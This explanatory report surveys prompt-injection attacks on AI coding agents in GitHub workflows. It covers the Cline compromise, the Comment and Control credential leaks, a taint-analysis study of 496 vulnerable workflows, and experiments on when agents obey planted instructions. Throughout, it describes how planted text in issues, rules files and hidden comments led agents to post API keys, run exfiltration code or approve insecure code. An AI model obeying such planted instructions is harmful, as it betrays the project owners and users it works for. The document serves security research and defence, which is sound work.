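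Anyone who stole the token through Cline's triage workflow almost certainly did so before Khan disclosed the flaw, because Cline removed the workflow half an hour after the disclosure. Khan's publication therefore can't explain the theft, though it may have prompted someone to use the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is among the accounts that date the attack too late. It describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after the disclosure, which is when the package appeared.

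Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter demonstrating a flaw. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for weaknesses. That attack used a command in a branch's name and involved no model. The package was harmless, which fits this explanation, but Cline had not invited anyone to publish altered software to its users.

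### How many people installed the package

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. Automated build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many people were affected. It is also close to ordinary traffic. The security company Socket, quoted by the AI Incident Database, put Cline's npm downloads at around 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours.

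The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, but it gives no figure, so the number of computers on which the package installed OpenClaw remains unknown.

The harm to each of them was probably small. Likhith warns that OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and runs a permanent background service that an attacker could use, but Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the package neither installed nor started this service. Cline's advisory rates the severity as low, which Bargury considers absurd for a compromised release. The rating is reasonable for what the package did, but the attacker could have run any other program on the same computers.

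### Comment and Control

The attacker in the Cline case needed the cache because the triage job held little worth stealing. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, disclosed attacks that steal credentials from the agent's own job. They called the method Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hacked computers. The attacker writes to the agent and reads the stolen credentials on GitHub, so the method needs no outside server.

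SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan confirmed the attack against three products:

- **Claude Code Security Review** checks pull requests for security flaws. The researchers put the instruction in a pull request's title, and the agent posted its own API key as a comment.
- **Gemini CLI Action** runs Google's agent on issues. Its prompt included the issue's title and body and the comments below it. The researchers began with the title and pressed harder in further posts until the agent published its Gemini API key on the issue page.
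- **GitHub Copilot Agent** writes a pull request for an issue that somebody assigns to it. The planted text was in the issue.

The attack on Claude's reviewer depends on which event triggers the reviewer. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks by default. An outsider could therefore steal the key only if the project used `pull_request_target` or another setup that supplied it. This restriction wouldn't stop someone who can create a branch in the repository. The attack on Gemini's agent didn't require such a setup, because it started from an issue.

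Copilot's case differs because a person normally assigns the issue and may read it first. But someone reading the page wouldn't see instructions in HTML comments, one of the places the researchers put them (securityv0, 2026). According to ThreatCluster, GitHub had also protected the running agent by removing credentials from its environment, scanning for secrets, and limiting its network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all three protections. A firewall can do little about a leak through GitHub itself, because the agent needs GitHub to do its job.

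Google paid a bounty of $1,337 for the Gemini report, but none of the three flaws received a CVE. According to securityv0, the vendors treated them as product bugs and handled them through their bounty programmes. Without a CVE, maintainers who had copied an old version of the component into their project's workflow would find no catalogue entry for the flaw.

### Tracing a stranger's text through a workflow

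Cline's workflow and the three products were each examined by hand. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the search of public workflows in which they also found the labelling agent in Codex's repository. They call the general flaw agentic workflow injection and divide it into two patterns by what carries out the harmful action.

In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the agent carries out the attacker's instructions with its own tools, as Cline's triage agent did when it installed the attacker's package. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the model only writes an answer, and a later step in the workflow uses that answer without checking it. This can happen even if the model has no tools.

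To find both patterns, the researchers adapted taint analysis, an established method for finding code injection. The program marks every value that an attacker can control as tainted, follows it through the code, and reports a flaw if it reaches an operation that could do harm. In Ruth's labelling workflow, the analysis would go like this:

1. Tomas can write an issue's title, so the title is tainted.
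2. The workflow pastes the title into the prompt, which makes the prompt tainted too.
3. If the prompt goes to an agent with tools, the program reports a prompt-to-agent flaw.
4. The model's answer, the name of a label, also counts as tainted.
5. A script puts that label on the issue. Because a tainted answer controls a change to the repository, the program reports a prompt-to-script flaw.
6. The program looks for a guard. If only people with write permission can start the workflow, it drops both reports.

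Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary taint analysis, which follows data as a program copies it from one place to another. A model doesn't necessarily copy anything from the title into its answer, but the title may still influence what it writes. For a call to a model *A*, the researchers' rule is

tainted(*u*), *u* ∈ Prompt(*A*), *v* ∈ Output(*A*) ⇒ tainted(*v*).

If any part of the prompt is tainted, the program treats everything the model produces from it as tainted. This overstates the danger when the model would ignore the attacker. But without this rule, the program would miss every prompt-to-script flaw, and these turned out to be the majority.

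### What the 496 confirmed flaws are

Among the 13,392 workflows, the program found 881 where an outsider's text could reach a model and then a sensitive operation. It dropped 362 because an effective guard kept outsiders from starting them, and reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms, and confirmed 496. Of the confirmed flaws, 419 were prompt-to-script and 103 were prompt-to-agent, with 26 counted as both.

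The researchers called a workflow "confirmed exploitable" if they read it and judged that an outsider could start it, that the outsider's text would reach the model, and that nothing effective would stop the model's output or tool calls from doing harm. They assumed the attacker could post to the project but not change its files or settings. They didn't establish that the model in each workflow would obey a planted instruction, which would require live tests such as those of Isbarov and colleagues.

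The 496 flaws also vary greatly in what an attacker could gain. About 79 per cent involved changing something on GitHub, which could range from mislabelling an issue to editing a project's content. About 62 per cent involved running a shell command or another tool. Very few are likely to lead to a project's publishing credentials, as Cline's did, but the exact number is unknown because the study didn't cover connections through a shared cache.

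Many of the flaws are copies of one another. In 393 of the confirmed cases, the workflow used GitHub's own `ai-inference` component, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. GitHub had published a template that used it to summarise new issues. The template inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so a quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early and make the shell run whatever followed. This is ordinary code injection, except that the attacker has to get the model to write the dangerous characters. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 reported workflows still used the old version.

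An official example for Gemini CLI spread in a similar way. It had the agent suggest labels for a batch of issues, and a script then applied them. The script checked that the labels existed but not that the agent had named an issue from the batch, so text planted in one issue could change the labels on a different one. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example. Google corrected the example after their report and revised its security guidance.

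The researchers compared their program with four existing scanners, none of which found more than 78 of the 496 flaws. The comparison favours their program because the list of 496 includes only flaws it had reported. When they checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, they found 13 real flaws that their program had missed. Their total therefore probably undercounts the workflows with such a path, though it may overcount those where an attack would succeed.

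Of the 496 flaws, 153 were already known to the community but still unfixed. The researchers prioritized 187 of the others, in repositories that looked active, and found that 102 of those repositories had no private channel for reporting security problems. They sent formal reports about the remaining 85. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 flaws.

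Two of the fixed flaws had received CVEs, and several more CVEs were pending. CVE-2026-44246 concerns nnU-Net, a program for analysing medical images, whose triage agent read the titles and bodies of new issues. CVE-2026-42848 concerns XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, whose agent read text from comments. Both projects ran Anthropic's ready-made component for Claude Code, but the CVEs cover the projects' own workflows. A workflow flaw can therefore receive a CVE, and the lack of one for Comment and Control reflects how the vendors handled the reports more than how serious the flaws were.

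## What decides whether planted text works?

Wang and colleagues' search of public workflows left open whether the models would follow a planted instruction. Other researchers have tested this by planting an instruction in a repository they control, letting an agent work there, and counting how often the agent follows it. Their attack success rates range from zero to 100 per cent. Much of the difference comes from where the text is, which model reads it and what the user asked for.

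### Reaching the text and obeying it

A planted instruction can fail because the agent never opens the file that contains it, or because the agent reads it and carries on with its own task. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured these separately. They planted an instruction to run a small script in open-source projects, then asked an agent to explain what each project did. The script printed two markers, and an attack counted as successful only if both appeared in the output of the agent's shell. If *R* is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the planted file, and *C* is the share of those in which it then ran the script, then

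attack success rate = *R* × *C*.

Folder depth mainly affected whether the agent read the planted text. When the text was in a source file two folders down, where projects usually keep their main code, the agent opened the file in 86 per cent of sessions and the attack succeeded in 38 per cent. Success fell to 24 per cent at three folders down and 8.5 per cent at four. At three, the agent read the instruction less often but obeyed it about as often when it did. At four, it was also less likely to obey the instruction after reading it.

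In a README, the position of the text instead affected whether the agent obeyed it. The agent opened the README in at least three quarters of sessions wherever the instruction was. It obeyed a plain instruction at the top in 8 per cent of those sessions and one at the end in 2 per cent, perhaps because by then it was treating everything in the file as documentation. The researchers also surrounded the instruction with imitations of the markers that separate a system message from other text. This version worked best at the end of the file, where the agent obeyed in 20 per cent of cases. The agent's written reasoning described the planted text as system instructions.

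The project's complexity seemed to matter too. With the instruction at the top of the README, attacks succeeded in 44 per cent of sessions in the simplest projects and 26.5 per cent in those with many interacting parts. For this reason, Day and colleagues recommend splitting code into small modules. But they compared existing projects, which also differed in other ways, such as programming language. Success ranged from 22 per cent in Java projects to 50 per cent in Ruby ones. The experiment therefore can't show that Ruth would make Tidebook safer by reorganising it.

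All these figures come from one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, running in one agent program, OpenCode. On the same ten projects, an instruction in the README worked 25.7 per cent of the time in one test and less than 10 per cent in another, so comparisons within a test are more informative than the rates themselves.

### The same request in two places

*R* is 1 for a rules file because the agent's software loads it automatically. Isbarov and colleagues tested whether models are also more likely to obey a request that arrives this way. They used GitInject, their program for running attacks in temporary repositories, to send AI reviewers pull requests containing planted text.

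In the main comparison, the researchers kept the model and workflow the same and changed only where they put the request. They put it either in the pull request's description or in a rules file added by the same unmerged pull request. The reviewing agent loaded that file as standing instructions.

The requests were meant to make the agent either publish a credential in its review or overlook a security flaw. GitInject could check for the credential by looking at the resulting comment. For the security flaw, another model judged whether each review had missed it, and the researchers checked the model's verdicts by hand. In the Claude version, the pull request added code meant to protect web forms, but the code compared secret values in a way that could help an attacker guess them. The planted rules file claimed that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons. Claude had pointed out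 the flaw without the rules file, but it approved of the comparison when the file was present.

They ran each test five times, and on GitHub every attack either worked all five times or failed all five:

| Model | Credential, via description | Credential, via rules file | Missed flaw, via description | Missed flaw, via rules file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failed | Worked | Failed | Worked |
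| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Failed | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| GPT-4o mini | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Isbarov and colleagues count 14 paired comparisons, two for each of the seven models that obeyed a request planted in a rules file. In 10 of them, the request worked in the rules file but failed in the description, and in the other 4 it worked in both. The count leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted the request in both places. Including them would change 10 of 14 to 10 of 18.

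The researchers argue that once the software has loaded a rules file from a fork, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. That explains why models that don't follow instructions in a stranger's description can still follow them in the same stranger's rules file. But a model can also refuse a request because of its content, regardless of who seems to have written it, and the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are consistent with that.

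The credential thefts depended on details of the workflows. The researchers changed Google's example to start on `pull_request_target` so that the job would have the Gemini API key. The Claude and OpenAI tests targeted the built-in token, which is read-only for forks and would probably be of little use to a thief in a public project. Making a reviewer overlook a flaw doesn't require any credential, so it would apply to more projects than credential theft.

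The result held across different wordings. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each request and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the paraphrases worked in the rules file, and none worked in the description.

Isbarov and colleagues also repeated both Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They wrote these workflows themselves, so the GitLab test didn't test GitLab Duo. The rules file worked in all five runs of each attack on both sites. The description failed every time on GitLab, as it had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, however, it worked in all five runs of the token theft and in one of the five runs meant to make the reviewer miss the flaw. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as a rules file, but they didn't examine the agent.

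### What five runs can establish

An attack that fails five times in a row may still succeed later. If a planted request succeeds in one run out of five on average, and the runs are independent, five consecutive runs will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An outsider who sent ten pull requests containing that request would have an almost 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

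Isbarov and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates that are compatible with a small number of trials. When all *n* runs fail, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43 per cent. By the same method, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The upper end would fall to 5 per cent only after 73 straight failures.

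The comparison between the two locations is more reliable than the individual rates. Where the rules file worked five times and the description failed five times, the two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, "failed" in the table doesn't mean "safe", especially because the researchers tried only a few requests and an attacker could keep looking for a better one.

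### Attacks that simulated tools miss

Most tests of prompt injection give the model imitation tools instead of running a real workflow, which is cheaper and can't do any damage. To see what these tests miss, Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs on GitHub. The comparison covered 69 "attack channels", each a combination of an attack, a model and a user's task. Fourteen of the 69 worked on GitHub.

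| Benchmark | Working attacks it missed | Failed attacks it counted as working | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 (15%) | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |

The agreement figures are misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo because they predicted failure every time, which was correct for 55 of the 69 channels.

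The benchmarks missed attacks because they didn't reproduce the machine that runs a workflow. On GitHub, the step that downloads a project's code can save the job's token in a configuration file. If planted text leads an agent to read that file, the agent finds a real token. The benchmarks' simulated shell returned nothing, so they recorded a failed attack even when the model had followed the planted text.

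The opposite error arose because real workflows have barriers that the imitation tools lacked. For instance, a sandbox may hide the token from the agent's commands or block connections to outside servers. GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. In a separate test, the researchers planted text in an error message and got Claude to move a project's release label to unreviewed code in all five runs, but they had used the repository owner's account. When they tried again from an outsider's fork, the job never ran, and they dropped the attack from their results.

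Isbarov and colleagues stress that nobody designed these three benchmarks to imitate GitHub's machines, and that a simulator that did so would narrow the gap. The percentages also depend on their choice of attacks. Of their ten attack tasks, six relied on features of a live machine and two ran into barriers that only a live machine has, so the 71 per cent isn't an estimate of how often AgentDojo misses attacks in general.

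Imitation tools can still show whether a model tries to do something harmful. Nakibly and Babo used them to replay the attacks they had found on GitHub.

### Which model, and which program runs it

Newer models were not always safe in GitInject's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the rules files that misled older models from the same companies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both rules files, although it refused both requests in the description. Isbarov and colleagues point out that two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and that they can't tell whether capability, training or the vendor's own instructions caused the differences.

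Planted text can cost a model's owner money even when the model refuses the instructions. The researchers filled a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a very long answer. The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in all five runs and cost about $1.11 per pull request. Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the owner pays for the text the model reads.

The highest rates for stealing data or running commands in a code editor come from an earlier generation of models. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot as they were in mid-2025. They took five rules files from a popular public collection, paired each with a real project, and planted instructions using a program called AIShellJack. The program had 314 instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Each instruction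 described a harmful task in neutral technical language and left the agent to work out the commands. The user then asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code) according to the rules.

In Cursor's automatic mode, in which the editor chooses the model, attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of tests, depending on the project. On one of the five projects, the researchers also compared editors running the same models:

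| Editor | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% |

Both models were safer in Copilot than in Cursor. Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot, so a model's vulnerability in one program may be a poor guide to its vulnerability in another. In Copilot, Gemini often ran only ordinary development commands and ignored the planted task. The cause of these differences is hard to identify because Liu and colleagues couldn't see the editors' internal records.

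The reported success rates are somewhat higher because the researchers' scoring program accepted partial matches between the commands an agent ran and the ones they expected. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program had identified attacks correctly in 99.1 per cent of cases, but only 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks had fully done what the attacker wanted. If the same share applied throughout, the highest rate for complete attacks would be about 75 per cent.

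The researchers also ran each test only once and let the editors run commands without asking the user. A user who checked every command might have stopped many of these attacks, but perhaps not all. In another test, the planted text contained instructions to write the harmful command into the project's source code, where it would run whenever someone ran the program. The agent did so in 277 of 314 attempts.

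The wording of the planted text had a large effect. In a smaller test with 20 harmful tasks, 17 succeeded when a heading presented the task as a compulsory first step. None succeeded without the heading, when the text only explained that the task was for debugging. The 84 per cent comes from instructions that worked well on the agents of 2025, so it doesn't estimate how today's agents would respond to the same text, or how the 2025 agents would have responded to a less insistent version.

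### What the user asked the agent to do

Liu and colleagues also varied the user's request and found that it mattered little. With each of five versions, including one that asked the agent to rewrite the README, 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. The planted text was in a rules file, which the agent used whatever the task. The user's request should matter more when the planted text is in a file that only some tasks require.

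In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted executable code in a project's build or test files, with no instruction to persuade the model. If the agent ran the file, the code would send a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. This attack is more like the 0DIN repository, where the agent ran a harmful script while setting up a project, than a planted issue. The attacker must be able to change the project's files, for example by taking over a maintainer's account.

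The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 real projects. The researchers combined four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of rules for the agent, and two ways of planting the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. They recorded two outcomes for each run:

- The attack succeeded if a test server received the stolen data.
- The agent raised an alert if it explicitly identified the planted code as suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it.

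A language model judged the alerts. Its verdicts gave the same overall alert rate as human reviewers' in a sample of 192 runs.

| User's task | Location of the planted code | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

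Zhu and colleagues report a gap of up to 4.5-fold between running tests and fixing bugs, although the rates in the table give 5.3-fold. The planted code was in a test file for both tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the request fairly well. An agent fixing a bug often ran only a few tests and never reached the planted code, while one that had to make all the tests pass usually ran it.

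Running tests was more dangerous than setting up a project, even among agents that had read the planted file. In runs without extra rules, about half of the agents that read the file while running tests went on to leak the data, compared with about a quarter during set-up. Alerts were also rarer during tests, at 11 per cent against 36 per cent. The researchers think an agent setting up a project sees the build files as something to check, whereas an agent running tests sees the test files as tools it is supposed to use. In axios, a popular networking library, the agent noticed a suspicious installation step during set-up, but when it had to run the tests, it executed the planted code and kept working on the failures.

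This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the planted code was in a build file for one task and a test file for the other. Agents may be more likely to flag strange code in a build file. The low alert rates for bug fixes and new features are also hard to interpret, since an agent can't flag a file it never opens.

To find realistic ways of phrasing a request, Zhu and colleagues collected screenshots of people's prompts from social media, sorted 635 prompts into 15 styles, and chose three that had produced distinctive results in a trial. A model then rewrote each task in those styles. The effects were small:

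| Style of request | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.8% | 12.7% | 62.3% |
| Vague and chatty | 21.1% | 11.9% | 58.0% |
| Very short, with details missing | 20.5% | 10.6% | 54.7% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% | 61.4% |

Only the very short requests differed from the standard ones by a statistically significant amount. The researchers give two incompatible explanations. They suggest in one passage that a short request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the planted code, but say in another that the agent does less work and stops before reaching it. The second explanation fits the results better, because agents given short requests didn't raise more alerts and completed fewer tasks. In one project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the standard request, compared with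 37 and two after the short one. Shorter requests wouldn't help Ruth much if they made her agent safer only because it left the job unfinished.

The researchers suspected that typing errors might distract an agent from suspicious code, and they describe one run in which this seems to have happened. But success rates with and without the errors differed by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

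Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the alert rate from 10.5 to 14.8 per cent but left the attack success rate at about 22 per cent. Some alerts came only after the code had run. Day and colleagues reduced successful attacks from 25.7 to 10.2 per cent with a rules file that forbade running scripts found in the project. But their rule prohibited almost exactly what the planted text called for, and an agent can't follow it strictly if its job is to run the project's tests.

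The program around the model seemed to matter here too. When the user asked for the tests, GPT-5.4 leaked the data in 44.7 per cent of runs in Codex but only 13.1 per cent in OpenCode. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar rate, 12.2 per cent. But Zhu and colleagues recorded only about a fifth of all tasks as completed in OpenCode, and none of 610 in Claude Code. Either their completion check didn't work properly with Claude Code, or the agent was getting very little done and so would have had fewer chances to run the planted code.

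## How often are such attacks attempted on GitHub, and do they succeed?

These success rates all come from attacks that researchers wrote and planted themselves. In a study published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments to learn how often people try such attacks in live projects. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in every 3.3 million items. They also searched the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and found attacks in four of them.

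### From 142.7 million posts to 2,281 findings

About two thirds of the posts came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests that people created between 1 June and 30 September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, which added comments and extended the search back to August 2025. However, in August 2026 the archive held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the complete collection, and it lacks pull request descriptions after early October 2025. The figures for June to September are therefore much more reliable than those for earlier months.

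An earlier study had searched the open web for suspicious phrases. Nakibly and Babo tried the same method on a month of posts, using a list they compiled of 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. In 53 cases, ordinary English happened to match a phrase, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch attacks. The search would also have missed any attack that was worded differently or written in another language.

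So the researchers looked for hidden text instead. Their program extracted HTML comments from the source of each post and discarded common markers left by well-known bots. A language model then flagged any remaining text that might be meant for an AI agent, and a stronger model reviewed the flagged text.

| Step | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Posts searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
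| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from templates | 5,251 |
| Left after manual review | 2,281 |

Templates caused the largest error. Suppose Ruth adds an HTML comment to Tidebook's pull request template, asking any agent that fills it in to name its model. GitHub copies the template, including the comment, into every new pull request. If 200 people each open one, a program that scans only the posts will count Ruth's one hidden instruction as 200 instructions by 200 authors.

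To correct for this, Nakibly and Babo fetched every version of the relevant templates since August 2025 and compared the hidden passages with them. They treated a passage as template text if it matched a comment in the template exactly, if one contained the other and the longer was at most twice the length of the shorter, or if the two had nearly the same vocabulary. For the vocabulary test, they required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85:

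*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

where *A* and *B* are the sets of distinct words in the two texts. This step removed 60 per cent of the findings that the stronger model had kept. It would have been easier to discard any text that appeared in many posts, but that would also have discarded an instruction that an attacker had posted many times.

The researchers then read all 5,251 remaining posts. They dropped 1,901 false alarms and owners' tests of their own agents, 11 declared security tests, and 30 posts that targeted ordinary shell scripts. They also dropped 1,028 markers because only conventional software read them or the researchers found no reader.

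The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 posts as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The review also found 11 attacks that the model had labelled as attempts to steer an agent's writing, which brought the total to 43. The model's labels therefore overstated the number of attacks about 24-fold and missed about a quarter of the real ones.

A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 posts, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

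An attack could conceivably have made the first model, GPT-5.6 Luna, report nothing, because the model read text written by attackers and later obeyed some of these same attacks. The researchers had instructed it to treat the hidden text purely as data, and the attacks they found mostly addressed triage agents and coding assistants, not classifiers. The model probably missed few attacks this way, but the manual review couldn't recover any that it didn't report.

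### What the hidden text was for

Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. They treat a project's instructions telling its own triage agent to skip an issue as configuration, but they count it as an attack when an outsider tells the same agent to skip a security check, even if the wording is identical.

| Purpose | Posts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
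| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A form tells agents not to edit the section meant for a human |
| Attacking another party's agent | 43 | 2% | An issue tells a triage agent to send its credentials to an outside server |

Some of the harmless text shows that real agents act on hidden instructions. The pull request template for fleetdm/fleet includes an instruction for any agent filling it in to add the names of its tool and model, and the agent had done so in the pull request that the researchers examined.

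The rate of AI-directed hidden text more than doubled between June and September, from 7.0 to 15.4 posts per million new issues and pull requests. Most of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents, and attacks had no clear trend.

Among the two million READMEs, 107 contained hidden text for agents, and in 80 of those the text only steered what agents write. The four attacks were two distinct ones, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of the same repository. In one, a project's lead developer had encoded an instruction telling language models to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation. The researchers counted the second as an attack because it removes the user's chance to object, but this is debatable, since a visitor may well want those steps.

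They also examined 250,000 READMEs in repositories created in a single week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects, and found no attacks. But the search would have missed a repository like 0DIN's, because that one contained no hidden instructions.

### Why a rare attack can keep happening to the same project

GitHub receives so many posts that even one attack in 3.3 million may not be negligible. The table applies that rate to the new issues and pull requests in each month that the complete collection covers.

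| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Attacks expected at one in 3.3 million | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 5.7 | 15 |
| July | 22.0 million | 6.6 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 7.5 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 8.9 | 4 |

Eleven of June's attacks came from one account on one day. Without those, there were 21 attacks in four months, or about one every six days across all of GitHub.

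How often a project is attacked depends on how many posts it receives and how attractive it is to attackers. If it gets *n* posts a year and a share *p* of them are attacks, it should expect *np* attacks a year. If Tidebook gets 240 posts a year, Ruth would see an attack about once in 14,000 years at the average rate.

The software company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week, or about 520,000 a year. At the average rate, it would expect one attack about every six years. But in late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw, designed to target automated workflows and those that use language models, sent malicious issues and pull requests to two of Datadog's public repositories. The comparison is loose because Datadog's pull request count includes its own employees' work, and hackerbot-claw also used ordinary code injection, which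 Nakibly and Babo don't count. Attackers don't choose projects at random, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a company that interests them.

The repository of Google's Gemini CLI gives a better estimate. It received four of the 43 attacks, one on 7 March, two on 29 July and one on 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. After the first attack, the repository therefore received three more in at most about 7,300 posts. This is at least one in about 2,400, more than a thousand times the average rate. The example is extreme, since no other project outside the one-day series of eleven received as many attacks, but the true rate could be even higher because the archive may have missed attacks between March and June.

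Projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic received 19 of the 43 attacks. In the four months with complete data, they received 15 of the 21 attacks that remain after excluding the one-day series, or about one every eight days, so their maintainers should treat such attacks as routine. The companies were among the first to run triage and review agents in public, and several also pay rewards for reports of security flaws.

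The average is also misleading because many of the 142.7 million posts probably never reach an agent that could do any damage. The rate among posts that do reach one must be higher, but Nakibly and Babo had no way to measure it.

### Who the attackers were and what they wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a particular agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these targeted an agent that triages issues, five an agent in an automated build or test job, and two an agent that reviews code. The other 19 targeted any agent that might read the post. All but four attacks were in issues, and the attackers usually put the hidden text below a plausible bug report or a small correction.

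The nine attacks that named the target's own tools or output fields were all against projects run by Google or Microsoft.

The attackers had three kinds of goal:

- **Stealing secrets (19 attacks).** Two issues in the repository of OpenAI's Codex, posted on consecutive days in April, targeted the agent that labels new issues. One posed as an update to the agent's instructions and told it to contact an outside server and print its environment, where a job's credentials may be stored.
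- **Using the agent for a side job (16).** The eleven posts from a single day in June belong here. One account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, telling any agent that came to fix it to first star all the account's repositories, follow the account and make a fork. The targets were the agents of people who volunteered to help.
- **Forging the agent's verdict (8).** An issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository contained a fake internal note claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue, and ordered the triage agent to let it through. Three issues in an Azure repository imitated official triage instructions in order to change the labels on somebody else's pull request.

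It is hard to tell whether the attackers were criminals. Six attacks sent data to request-capture services that researchers often use. For the 35 attacks whose author still has an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. This suggests researchers and bounty hunters more than people using throwaway accounts, although a criminal using a stolen account would look the same. Either way, GitHub's limit on accounts less than a day old would have stopped very few of these attacks.

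Repository owners wrote the eleven bait issues and two other posts. Of the remaining 30 attacks, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that its user had since deleted.

### Planted text that stays online

On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo fetched every attack again. The hidden text was intact in 34 of the 43. Someone had edited one, and eight were gone. Seven of the eight were bait issues, which disappeared when their author deleted the repositories. Microsoft's wassette was the only project under attack that had removed the post. Excluding the bait issues, 30 of 32 attacks were still online.

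Some maintainers had closed the issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. Others may not have noticed the hidden text. The attacks may also be out of date, because the project could have changed its agent or tools.

### Imitating a project's own hidden notes

The notes that projects leave for their own agents may become a more serious problem than the attacks. In the marcusquinn/aidevops project, several agents share the work, and they use hidden comments to keep notes and to prevent two agents from doing the same job. To claim a task, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random code. It waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task.

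This use is spreading quickly. Between June and September, it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 posts per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing it in the complete collection rose from 11 to 69. But five projects accounted for 56 per cent of the notes. Almost half the notes were in comments, which the researchers could see only through the incomplete archive, so the real number must be much larger.

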